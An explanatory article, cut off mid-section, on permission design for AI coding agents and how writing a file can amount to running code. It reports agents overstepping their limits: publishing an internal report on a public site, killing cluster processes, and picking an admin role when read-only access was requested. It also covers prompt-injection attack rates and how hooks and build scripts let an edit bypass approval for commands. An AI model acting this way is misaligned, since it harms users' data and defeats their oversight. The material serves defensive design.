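# When writing a file amounts to running code: permission design for AI agents

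## How agent permissions sort actions into reading, writing and executing

Permission design for AI agents is the practice of deciding what a language model may do on a computer without first asking a person. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, programs and networks. The most widely used agents write software. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and GitHub Copilot all work inside a developer's project folder, often on the developer's own machine, where a wrong action can destroy work or leak a password. Their makers set rules for which actions need approval, and most of those rules are based on the distinction between reading, writing and executing, which operating systems have used since the 1970s.

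### One request, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent can act on a machine only through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to perform one action each, such as reading a file, replacing some lines or running a command. Every call goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out the calls and enforces permissions.

Suppose a developer types "fix this failing test". The harness sends that sentence to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model has not yet seen the project, so it typically replies with a tool call to search for the test by name, then with calls to read the test file and the code it tests. The harness checks each call against its permission rules, performs it, and sends the result back to the model. If the test expects a price rounded to two decimal places but the code rounds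 to three, the model returns a tool call to edit one line. The harness checks that call too and, depending on the settings, either changes the file or shows the developer the proposed change and waits for approval.

To find out whether the repair worked, the model requests a shell command that runs the project's tests. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter runs. The request leads to another permission check and possibly another pause. If the tests pass, the model writes a short summary with no tool call, and the work stops.

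The permission check always comes between the request and the action. In Claude Code, it happens inside the harness's own process before the tool runs, according to University of Vermont guidance. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* adds that the harness, not the model, enforces the rules, so a prompt instruction can change what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. Developers can write rules that deny an action, ask about it or allow it. The harness checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

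Some calls need no rule. Anthropic's examples are reading a file inside the working folder and running a read-only shell command. Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, including those that list a folder or print a file. Each of these commands is a program that runs, but the harness classifies them as reading because of what they are expected to do.

### Where the three verbs come from

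Researchers at Bell Labs built Unix, an ancestor of macOS and the pattern for Linux, and it grew up on machines that many people shared. Every Unix file has an owner and a group. It carries a separate set of permissions for the owner, for the group's members and for everyone else. Read permission lets a program see the file's contents, write permission lets it change them, and execute permission lets it ask the operating system to start the file as a program. At each attempt the kernel, the core of the operating system, looks up whose account the requesting program runs under and compares that account with the file's settings. (On a folder the same three permissions cover listing the names inside, adding or removing entries, and passing through to what the folder contains.)

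Unix treats read, write and execute as independent permissions, so an owner can let other people run a program without letting them read it. These permissions do little to separate an agent from its user, because an agent on a developer's machine normally runs under the developer's account and the kernel gives both the same rights. Restricting the agent further requires a second layer of checks, which the harness supplies.

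Designers of that second layer kept the verbs and arranged them in an order of rising risk. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

- Reading leaves the machine as it was.
- Writing changes something, but the developer can look at the change and reverse it, especially where a version-control system such as Git keeps the earlier copies.
- Executing a command can do whatever the developer's account can do, including deleting a folder or sending a file to a stranger, and no version history calls back a file that has left the machine.

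In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs commands within user-controlled limits on file and network access. Running commands on the user's computer is among the things Codex does most often, and Bolin notes that it carries risk.

This ordering seems to depend largely on how easily an action can be undone. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends a setting that permits edits when it starts in a folder under version control, and read-only in other folders. Anthropic likewise suggests its edit-accepting mode to developers who would rather review changes afterwards, in their editor or in Git, than approve them one by one.

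This order is only rough. A read can expose a password, so some products let users make particular files unreadable. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents a newer system, still in beta, that offers three values for any path: read, write and deny. The system has no execute value for files. Commands run under a profile that determines which files they can read or change and which network addresses they can contact.

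### The order in current products

The main settings of Claude Code and Codex follow the same progression. The table draws on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

| Product | Setting | What goes ahead without asking the user |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | Manual | Reads |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | Reads, file edits, and common file commands such as copying and moving |
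| Claude Code | Auto | Nearly everything, with background safety checks |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without those checks |
| Codex | Read-only | Reads |
| Codex | Workspace-write | Reads, edits and routine commands inside the project folder |
| Codex | Full access | Everything |

Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the agent explores and proposes changes before making any. Another mode, for automated jobs, blocks any action the user has not approved in advance.

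Claude Code and Codex handle commands differently. A Claude Code user can have edits accepted automatically and still approve most commands individually. The middle setting in Codex allows both editing and running commands, and restricts where the agent can act instead of which type of action it can take. Commands run inside a sandbox, an operating-system boundary that limits which files and networks they can reach, and a test runner that Codex starts inherits the same limits. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond those limits.

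Codex used to offer a stricter policy, "untrusted", which automatically ran only known-safe reads and asked before running commands that could change anything. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an independent blog post, that OpenAI removed it in a release of 20 August 2026. Its replacement asks only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary, so most edits inside the project no longer produce a prompt. This matches the current default, "Ask for approval". Under that setting, Codex can edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands, but it asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace.

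In March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks proposed actions, taking over most of the user's role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. By late November, according to Anthropic, auto mode was the built-in default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, and so do sessions in organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

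The reviewer model mainly checks shell commands and network operations. Reads and edits inside the working folder mostly skip it, except for edits to protected paths, which are files and folders that stay guarded even where writing is otherwise allowed. By default, every edit to an ordinary project file used to trigger a prompt, but now no one reviews the edit before it is made. The new default still ranks writing as riskier than reading and executing as riskier than writing, but review now generally starts at executing instead of writing.

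GitHub Copilot offers a similar alternative, an "assisted" setting between manual and allow-all. Since 26 October, this setting has used a language model to judge each request to run a command, reach a file path or open a web address. Requests that the model classifies as clearly safe proceed, and the user decides the rest (GitHub, 2026).

Anthropic argues for the change by saying that people had stopped reading the prompts, 97% of which they approved. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had little to lose in a practice environment, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for developers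 protecting their own code. But Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which suggests that many developers working on real projects had stopped relying on the prompts too.

### Hostile text and honest mistakes

One reason to restrict an agent is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as a single run of text, and can fail to keep them apart. A web page could, for example, contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks of this general kind, ten times each, in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with a reviewer model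 in place and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards, so the ranking deserves less weight than the finding that such attacks still sometimes worked against a leading product.

An agent can do the same damage without an attacker. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, all of which auto mode stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Permissions can help with or without an attacker,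 because the harness can block an action regardless of what led the model to request it.

### A test script, an hour later

Suppose a developer lets an agent edit files in a project but not run anything. The developer asks for test output that is easier to follow, so the agent edits the script that starts the tests, adding a line that prints the date before they begin. The harness classifies the tool call as a write to a project file, which the settings allow. The rule against execution doesn't apply because the agent hasn't asked to run a command.

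An hour later the developer runs the tests from a terminal, and the date appears at the top of the output because the agent's line has run. It ran with all the rights of the developer's account and outside any sandbox around the agent. The harness had no tool call to check, because the developer typed the command.

Both permission settings worked as designed, since the agent could edit files but could not run commands. Printing a date is harmless, but a mistaken line in the same place would also have run, as would one inserted by a prompt injection. This is deferred execution, a write that takes effect later, when a reader (any program or model that takes in the file) acts on what was written. Here the reader was the command interpreter that ran the script. The argument for ranking an edit below a command was that the developer could inspect the edit and undo it. In this project, that argument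 held for only one hour, and only if the developer looked at the edit.

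## Why the execute permission does not cover interpreted files

Operating systems had this problem decades before language models could run shell commands. A user can run a script that lacks execute permission by starting its interpreter, a program that reads instructions from a file and carries them out, and giving it the script as input. The script then runs as if it had the permission. Corbet (2020) wrote in *From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()* that the execute-permission bits control only "some of the time" whether a file's contents can run.

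### Direct and indirect launches

When a user types a program's path, the command interpreter asks the kernel to run that file. On Linux the request goes through four steps, whose order is visible in the Linux kernel's *exec* code:

1. The kernel opens the file for execution. It checks that the user's account has execute permission and that the storage area holding the file allows programs to run. Security modules, which are optional kernel components that enforce extra rules, can refuse at this point.
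2. The kernel prepares the identity under which the new program will run. The security modules get a second chance to refuse, now with the program's arguments and environment in view.
3. Only then does the kernel look at the contents. A compiled program has a recognisable header, while a script usually opens with a line naming its interpreter.
4. The kernel replaces the calling process's memory with the compiled program, or with the interpreter if the file is a script, and starts it.

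A script launched this way needs execute permission to pass the first step, and read permission so that the interpreter can open and read it.

If the user starts the interpreter and names the script as its input, all four steps apply to the interpreter, which passes them because it is an ordinary installed program. The interpreter then opens the script, and the kernel checks for read permission and hands over the bytes. A program that counts the lines in a file would make the same request, so the kernel cannot tell which of the two programs will act on what it reads. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, which covers a security module that lets only verified code run, describes scripts opened this way as "merely text files that are read".

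Administrators run into the same limit with "noexec", an option that forbids execution across a whole storage area and is often applied to folders for temporary files, where any program can write. Neither a compiled program nor a script saved there can be started directly, but an interpreter installed elsewhere can still read the script and carry it out. Salaün (2024) explains in *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* that noexec can handle compiled programs on its own, but that scripts need an addition to the kernel.

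On most machines, it matters little that the execute permission does not cover interpreted files, because anyone who can read a script can copy it to their own folder and mark the copy executable. It matters more on a locked-down system, where administrators block execution in every location a user can write to. Interpreters are then the remaining way to run unapproved instructions.

### Memory that is writable or executable, never both

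Memory in a running program has a similar problem. The program's instructions are stored alongside its data, and the processor runs whatever bytes it finds at the address it has reached. Attackers exploited this by sending a program more input than it had set aside room for. The excess replaced the address where the processor would continue with the address of the input itself, so the processor ran the input as code.

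The defence is a rule that a memory page, the small block in which the kernel allocates memory, may be writable or executable but not both. OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system, adopted the rule in 2003 under the name W^X ("write xor execute"). Microsoft followed in 2004 with Data Execution Prevention, which stops the processor from running code in pages meant for data. Input arrives in a writable page, so if the processor is misdirected there, the hardware blocks the instruction fetch and the program crashes.

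The rule works for machine code because machine instructions have no effect until the processor fetches them, and the processor checks the page's permission at every fetch. A script stays in ordinary data pages the whole time it runs. The processor executes only the interpreter's instructions, so interpreting a hostile script doesn't break any memory rule.

Some interpreters do turn scripts into machine instructions. A just-in-time compiler translates the most frequently run parts of a script while it runs, and browsers depend on this for speed. The compiler has to write new instructions and then run them, which W^X appears to forbid. Usually, it writes them into a page that is not executable, then has the kernel make the page executable and no longer writable. A stricter policy, under which a page that was ever writable can never become executable, needs an exemption for such compilers.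 The IPE documentation lists their output among the things the module cannot verify, since the program generates the code at runtime.

Tightening the rule can break software. In early 2025, a new version of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, stopped making one region of memory executable for add-on libraries marked as requiring it. A bug report on Sourceware (2025), where glibc's developers track problems, listed Discord, some Steam games and the Julia programming language among the software affected.

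W^X keeps attackers from bringing in new instructions, but Hovav Shacham showed in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (2007) that they may not need any. In return-oriented programming, the attacker supplies a list of addresses. Each address points to a few instructions that are already in the program or its libraries and end in a "return", which sends the processor to the next address. The attacker writes only data, and every instruction comes from a page that is properly executable, so W^X is never violated. Shacham found that the standard C library alone contained enough of these fragments to carry out any computation.

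The list of addresses is in effect a program, and the fragments of existing code are its interpreter. So even in the processor, banning new code does not stop written data from controlling what existing code does.

### Asking the kernel before interpreting

Linux developers looked for a way to apply the kernel's execution rules to scripts, even though the kernel can detect only that a script file is being read. The idea came from CLIP OS, a hardened system built by France's cybersecurity agency, which had used its own version, with modified interpreters, for more than a decade. Salaün posted his first proposal for the main kernel on 12 December 2018 and the twenty-third version exactly six years later. According to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*, Linus Torvalds merged the work on 23 January 2025, for Linux 6.14.

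The result is a flag, AT_EXECVE_CHECK, that a program adds to an existing request for launching files. With the flag set, the kernel performs the checks for a launch but launches nothing. An interpreter that supports it goes through this sequence when it receives a script:

1. It opens the script for reading, as before.
2. It passes the open file to the kernel with the flag set. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) recommends passing the open file instead of its path, so that nobody can swap in a different file between the check and the reading.
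3. The kernel carries out the first two steps of a direct launch and stops before looking at the contents.
4. The kernel returns zero if it would have allowed the launch, and otherwise the same error code a real attempt would have produced.
5. The interpreter decides whether to go ahead.

An interpreter could not test whether the system allows a file to run by launching it normally, because the kernel would start a different interpreter if the file's first line named one. Checking only the file's execute permission would not be enough either, because that would leave out the security modules' rules.

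The last step depends on two settings the kernel stores with each process, called securebits. When SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE is on, interpreters should refuse files that fail the check. When SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE is on, they should refuse commands that a user types or passes as a snippet of text. The program that sets up a session, a service or a container (an isolated environment for running software) can turn these settings on and lock them. The kernel's documentation describes four combinations.

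| Restrict files | Deny interactive | What the interpreter should do | Suggested use |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check so that it shows up in logs | The default, and preparation for stricter settings |
| On | Off | Refuse scripts that fail the check, accept typed commands | Sessions of trusted users who might run a bad script by accident |
| Off | On | Run any script, refuse typed commands | Services whose scripts are verified by other means |
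| On | On | Refuse both | System services that need only trusted scripts |

Salaün separated the check from its enforcement because many legitimate scripts have never had execute permission, and refusing them all at once would break working systems. Administrators can log the failures and correct the permissions before enforcing the check.

The aim is to apply the same rules to a script whether the user runs it directly or through an interpreter. This is harder for text piped in from another program, because the interpreter cannot reliably determine which file the text came from. Salaün recommends forbidding such input on secure systems.

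### Why interpreters have to cooperate

The kernel only reports whether a script may be executed, and the interpreter has to enforce the result. An interpreter that never makes the call to check can still read scripts as text, and the kernel will permit it. The IPE documentation warns that existing interpreters gain no protection until someone adds this call. A script can also load libraries of further scripts, and the interpreter must check each of those separately.

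A Python flaw made public in March 2026 shows how easily an interpreter can leave one way of loading code unchecked. Python has a special function for opening files it is about to run, so that monitoring tools can watch for them. According to BellSoft's *CVE-2026-2297* (2026), the part of Python that loads an older kind of precompiled module opened those files without using the function, so the monitoring never triggered. The bug did not involve AT_EXECVE_CHECK, but an interpreter that made that kernel check inside the special function would have missed the same files.

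A script can also change after it passes the check. The kernel blocks attempts to open a directly launched program's file for writing while the program runs, but it does not protect scripts this way, so a hostile process could alter a script between the check and the reading. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)* (Salaün, August 2025) proposed letting interpreters lock a script against changes. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file-system layer, rejected the idea because he thought the work belonged in applications and that a way to make arbitrary files unwritable would itself cause breakage. Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, suggested that interpreters could load scripts the way the kernel loads compiled programs, and complained that Salaün had never specified which attackers the scheme was meant to stop. Salaün agreed that his proposal was not a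 good approach but maintained that the problem was real.

By mid-2026, most of the visible progress was in the kernel and the software closest to it. Huang (2025) submitted a patch connecting the check to IPE, which until then could verify an interpreter but not its scripts. The module's current documentation covers the feature. Rust added the flag to its system bindings in December 2025. In *add execveat syscall wrapper*, dated 30 June 2026, Soss (2026) proposed adding it to musl, a C library common on small Linux systems.

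Progress on the interpreters themselves is harder to find. Salaün linked to a trial version for Python in 2024, and in August 2025 Weston and Huruli wrote in *Azure Linux with OS Guard* that Microsoft engineers were contributing changes for Bash and Python. Draft documentation for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, describes code integrity on Linux as "not yet implemented". There is no clear public sign that a standard release of any of the three enforces the check. For now it is safest to assume that an interpreter on a developer's machine will run any script it can read.

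### What the check would do for an agent's edit

Even if every interpreter on the developer's machine made the check, the agent's line would probably still run. The test script from the previous section probably has execute permission already, because the developer runs it every day, and an edit normally leaves a file's permissions unchanged. The kernel would therefore return zero when the developer runs the tests. The check establishes whether the system's rules allow the file to run, and those rules don't take into account who last changed it.

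According to the kernel's documentation, the scheme makes sense only alongside a consistent policy, such as write xor execute applied to files. Under that policy, files a user can change must not be executable, and all executable files must come from a trusted source. This suits a network firewall or a cloud server that comes with all its software. The IPE documentation recommends the module for such fixed-function devices and describes its use on general-purpose computers as a long way off.

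A project folder has to break the rule, because programming consists largely of changing files and then running them. An agent that could edit only files that never run would be of little use to a programmer. Salaün, posting as l0kod (2020) in *O_MAYEXEC*, conceded early on that restrictions of this kind do not make sense on every system, "especially developers' ones".

### Executable by which program?

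In his conference slides *Closing the script execution control gap*, Salaün (2024) gives a definition of execution that he labels subjective. It covers both data that the processor interprets and data that executable code interprets. The second category is very broad, since almost every program interprets data of some kind.

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of security research that starts from that breadth. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2013), by Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Michael Locasto, sets out its theory. A program that accepts input contains code for each form the input can take, and the input determines which of that code runs, in what order and with what values. The input therefore controls the program much as a script controls an interpreter. Shacham's lists of addresses are an extreme case, because they make the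 program do things its programmers never intended.

LangSec's practical advice is to define exactly which inputs a program accepts, keep that set as simple as the job allows, and reject any other input before acting on any part of it. A photo viewer that follows this advice can still receive any picture, but the picture can only change what appears on the screen. The advice helps less with a shell or Python, because the purpose of these programs is to accept arbitrary instructions.

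Whether a file is executable depends on which program will read it. The kernel's developers wrote a toy interpreter called "inc" to show interpreter authors what to do (Salaün, 2024, *samples/check-exec*). In inc, a plus sign adds one to a counter, so a file with a plus sign on each of three lines is a working program that counts to three. With the file and its permissions unchanged, a text editor will display three plus signs and Python will report an error.

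The kernel's documentation likewise calls for checks on all files containing executable code "from the point of view of the interpreter". Salaün counts even seccomp filters, which list the kernel requests a process may make, as executable code because they change how a process behaves. A proposed Windows integrity check for Node.js (rdw-msft, 2024, in *src*) covers JSON files as well as JavaScript, although most programs treat JSON only as data.

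The set of programs that read a file can also change while the file stays the same. On Linux, an administrator can register an interpreter for any file format, after which files of that format can be launched like programs. Installing a new tool can have a similar effect if the tool looks for a settings file with a particular name and acts on its contents. A harness approves a write based on the file's path and new contents at that moment. But whether the write amounts to running code depends on programs the harness may have no information about, some of which the developer may not have installed yet.

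## The difference between what a program may touch and what it can cause

Even with information about every program on the machine, a harness would need a way to work out what a write could cause. Computer scientists began treating this as a mathematical question in the 1970s, when many people shared each computer and wanted to know whether another user could ever gain access to their files. The first models tracked only permissions. Describing deferred execution requires the later models, which also cover what programs do with their permissions.

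### The access matrix

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. Butler Lampson introduced it in 1971, and *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave it a form that textbooks still teach. Each row stands for a subject, anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column stands for an object, anything a subject can act on, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, since one program can hold rights over another. The cell in row s and column o, written P[s, o], contains the set of rights s has over o, such as read, write and own.

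Commands change the matrix. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. There are six possible operations: entering a right into a cell, deleting one, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. The command by which an owner shares a file, for example, has one condition and one operation:

- Condition: own is in P[owner, file].
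- Operation: enter read into P[friend, file].

In an example from the paper, a process named Sam creates a file named Data, which makes Sam its owner, and gives another process, Joe, the right to read it. Sam might first want to know whether that right could spread further. Harrison and his co-authors say that a command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Sam could always share the file again, so a useful test leaves out Sam and anyone Sam trusts. Here, only an owner can share a file and no command passes on ownership, so Joe can't give anyone else the right to read Data.

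Coding agents also have commands that change permissions. If a user answers a prompt by allowing an action from then on, the answer gives the agent a new permission. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points out that older systems separate the right to use a permission from the right to grant it, whereas in coding agents anyone who can answer a prompt implicitly has the right to grant permissions.

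### Why no algorithm settles every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses Turing machines, idealised computers that work on an endless tape of cells with one symbol in each. At each step, the machine looks at its current state and the symbol under its head, writes a symbol, changes state and moves one cell left or right. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof converts any Turing machine into a protection system that imitates it:

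1. Each tape cell the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, which only the subject under the head holds.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. The command checks for a particular state and symbol, deletes both, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject.
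5. If the head moves past the last cell, the command also creates a subject to extend the tape.

The right that represents the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will halt, which no algorithm can do.

The construction needs commands that perform several operations at once and an unlimited supply of new subjects. If either is missing, safety becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. If every command performs a single operation, the algorithm can be reasonably fast for any given system. But the paper calls such systems "not terribly realistic", and even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and fixed a mistake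 in the proof for single-operation systems. Several textbooks had copied the mistake, which did not affect the main theorem.

If no command can create anything, the matrix keeps its size, and a program could in principle try every possible state. But three subjects and two files already make a matrix of fifteen cells, which with three kinds of right has 2^45 possible states, or about 35 trillion. Deciding safety in this case is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Forbidding deletion instead, so that commands can only add rights, leaves safety undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

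### Taking and granting

A more practical restriction is to fix the commands in advance. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder did this in 1976 with the take-grant model, which draws permissions as a graph. An arrow from one party to another carries a label listing the rights the first holds over the second. Besides read and write, there are two special rights, take and grant. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, set out four rules:

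- **Take:** a subject with the take right over another party may copy any right that party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over another party may give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject may create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject may give up rights it holds.

Suppose Abel has the take right over Baker, and Baker may read a file. The graph has two arrows, from Abel to Baker and from Baker to the file. Abel takes the read right from Baker, which adds a third arrow directly from Abel to the file.

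Now suppose Abel has only the grant right over Baker, so Abel can give Baker rights but can't copy any of Baker's. Abel can still gain the right to read the file if Baker cooperates. Abel creates an empty object, keeps the take right over it, and gives Baker the grant right over it. Baker then grants the object the right to read the file, and Abel takes that right from the object. Bishop and Snyder use a similar sequence to show that creating an object can allow a transfer that the original arrows don't.

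Even so, the safety question, whether one party can ever obtain a right, is easy to answer in this model. The answer depends on whether the graph contains certain patterns of take and grant arrows, which an algorithm can search for in time proportional to the size of the graph.

### Getting the effect without the right

Joe can't pass on the right to read Data, but he can copy its contents into a file of his own that others may read. The access matrix would show no leak of the right to read Data. Harrison and his co-authors deliberately left out what programs do with the data they can access, and this is also missing from the original take-grant model.

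Bishop and Snyder distinguished two ways a user can acquire information. In *de jure* acquisition, the user gets the right to read a file and uses it. In *de facto* acquisition, the user gets the information, usually with other people's help, and may never hold that right. In their example, Baker and Charlie can both read and write a mailbox file. Baker asks Charlie to copy a private file into the mailbox, Charlie does so, and Baker reads the copy. This isn't quite equivalent to having the right to read the original, because Baker depends on Charlie to copy it accurately and won't see later changes to it.

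The two kinds of acquisition can combine. If Abel has the take right over Baker, Abel can take the right to read the mailbox and see Charlie's copy as well, although Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

Bishop and Snyder wrote rules for these indirect transfers and showed that an algorithm can check for them as quickly as for direct ones. Most of the paper is about reading, but at the end they note that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives equally valid rules for influence in the other direction. Two of the swapped rules are enough to describe deferred execution:

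- If one subject can write a file and a second subject reads it, the first can in effect write to the second.
- If one subject can in effect write to a second, and the second can write a file, the first can in effect write that file.

Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone cooperates fully, which they call prudent but perhaps unrealistic. They suggest counting how many parties would have to conspire, since a large conspiracy is harder to arrange. That measure works better for people than for automated programs. If a program runs whatever script it finds in a certain place, anyone who can write that script can control what it runs without having to persuade anyone.

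In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller framed the distinction as one between permission and authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to objects it can reach directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Bishop and Snyder had used "authority" for rights held directly, which Miller calls permissions. In his example, Alice may write to a system's password file and Bob may not, but Bob may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority to write the file. That authority depends on Bob's permission to contact Alice, her permission to write, and her behavior. If she starts refusing, Bob loses the authority even though no permissions have changed. Miller defined the terms informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed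 mathematical definitions.

If Alice is a program that takes instructions from a file, Bob can use permission to write that file instead of sending her messages. Write permission on a file therefore gives its holder part of the authority of any program that takes instructions from it. How large a part depends on how much the file's contents can make the program do.

### An agent, a build server and a developer

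Take a project with three subjects. An agent edits code, a build server automatically turns the code into finished software, and a developer uses the result. Two files matter here. The build script contains the instructions the server follows, and the release is the finished program it produces. The direct permissions are:

| Subject | Build script | Release |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Agent | Read, write | None |
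| Build server | Read | Read, write |
| Developer | Read, write | Read, execute |

Suppose also that nobody can change these permissions. Then no right can ever enter a new cell, so the system is safe in the 1976 sense for every right in the table. Someone looking only at the table would conclude that the agent can't affect the release.

What happens in practice depends on the readers. Whenever the build script changes, the server runs it with all the rights of its own account. The developer then installs and runs each new release. Once this behaviour counts, each subject can cause much more:

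- **The agent** can change the build script directly and the release through the server. Once the developer runs that release, code that originated with the agent can do anything the developer's account may do.
- **The build server** can change the release directly. If an attacker took over the server, a hostile release could use the developer's account to rewrite the build script too.
- **The developer** can change the build script directly and the release through the server.

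All three can therefore change both files, even though the agent has no permission on the release and the server has no permission to write the script. The server has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Now suppose the server reads a version number from the file instead of a script, and rejects anything that isn't a number. The table of permissions stays the same because the agent can still write to the file, but the agent can now change only the number on the release. The agent would also have less authority if the server still ran a script from the file but waited for the developer to approve each change to it. The agent could then bring about a new release only with the developer's approval.

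*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in three coding agents. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which parties would have to act together to cause each one. In Codex, 597 of the outcomes were possible when the user had to approve requests, and all 599 were possible with full access, but the share that the agent could cause alone rose from 53% to 100%. OpenCode's planning and building settings have different permissions, but each allowed the same 537 outcomes, and none required a second party.

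The figures show what is possible under each setting, not how often it happens. They also count a user who approves a prompt as a necessary second party, even if that user doesn't read it. Claude Code's users approve the great majority of their prompts, so requiring a second party probably protects less than the counts suggest. Still, the names and stated permissions of these settings are a poor guide to what an agent can cause.

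### A safe overestimate and its price

The 1976 theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for every system, but safety in a particular system may still be easy to decide, as it is in the take-grant model. Miller says that people often misread the theorem as making this kind of analysis hopeless. An analyst can also overestimate which permissions someone could gain. Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that such a conservative bound gives "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'", and they apply the same approach to authority. If an analyst assumes that every program will do the worst its permissions allow, and still finds no route from the agent to the release, there is no route that relies on those permissions.

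Worst-case analysis can rarely give a reliable "no" for an edit in a project folder. Suppose the agent corrects a spelling mistake in a help page. The developer reads help pages, and the analysis assumes that the developer might do anything the page suggests, so the correction gets the same "maybe" as an edit to the build script. A harness that blocked every "maybe" would stop the agent from doing its job, and one that asked about every "maybe" would be back to prompting for nearly every edit.

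A narrower bound on what a program can cause must account for what other programs do with the files it writes. Miller calls this kind of bound safe and useful because it rules out every dangerous arrangement and often allows harmless ones. It depends on correct assumptions about those other programs, and a software update can make the assumptions false without changing any permissions.

The readers' behaviour cannot always be predicted when they can run arbitrary code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous second one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program will finish, and no algorithm can do that in every case. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete,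 like the access matrix without creation. Franco and Gershenson also find that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. The build example is similar, since an agent that only edits text and a server that only follows its script may each look harmless.

The paper's title claims more than its proof shows. The proof rules out a test that gives the right answer for every agent, but a test can still be safe if it rejects every agent it can't show to be harmless, including some that are. A designer then has to find a test that rejects few enough harmless agents to be useful.

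Harrison and colleagues compared their theorem to a problem in programming language design. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows some piece of text to be read in two ways, and no algorithm can determine, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous. Language designers work around this by choosing grammars that pass a simple test. Every grammar that passes is unambiguous, although some that fail are also unambiguous.

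Permission designers can do much the same with programs that read a file. If a server accepts only a version number, they can easily show that it gives the agent very little authority. If the server runs any script it finds, it is safest to assume that an agent allowed to write the script can do anything the server's account can do.

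## Configuration files, build scripts and hooks

Like build servers, code editors, Git, package managers and the agents themselves look for files with particular names in a project folder and run code because of what they contain. Their behaviour is documented, so a harness can keep a list of these files and treat writing to one as cautiously as running a command. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) all have such a list.

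### Which program reads the file, and when

According to Docker's *Workspace trust*, several kinds of project file run code during normal development work, such as committing a change, building the software or opening the project in an editor. Git hooks are one example. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a fixed point in its work, and many teams use a Git hook to check code formatting before each commit. An agent that writes a Git hook arranges for a command to run at the developer's next commit without asking permission to run it.

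| Kind of file | Reader | When it takes effect |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Editor settings and tasks | The code editor | When the developer opens the project, or as soon as the file changes |
| Git configuration and hooks | Git | At the next commit, push or other Git operation |
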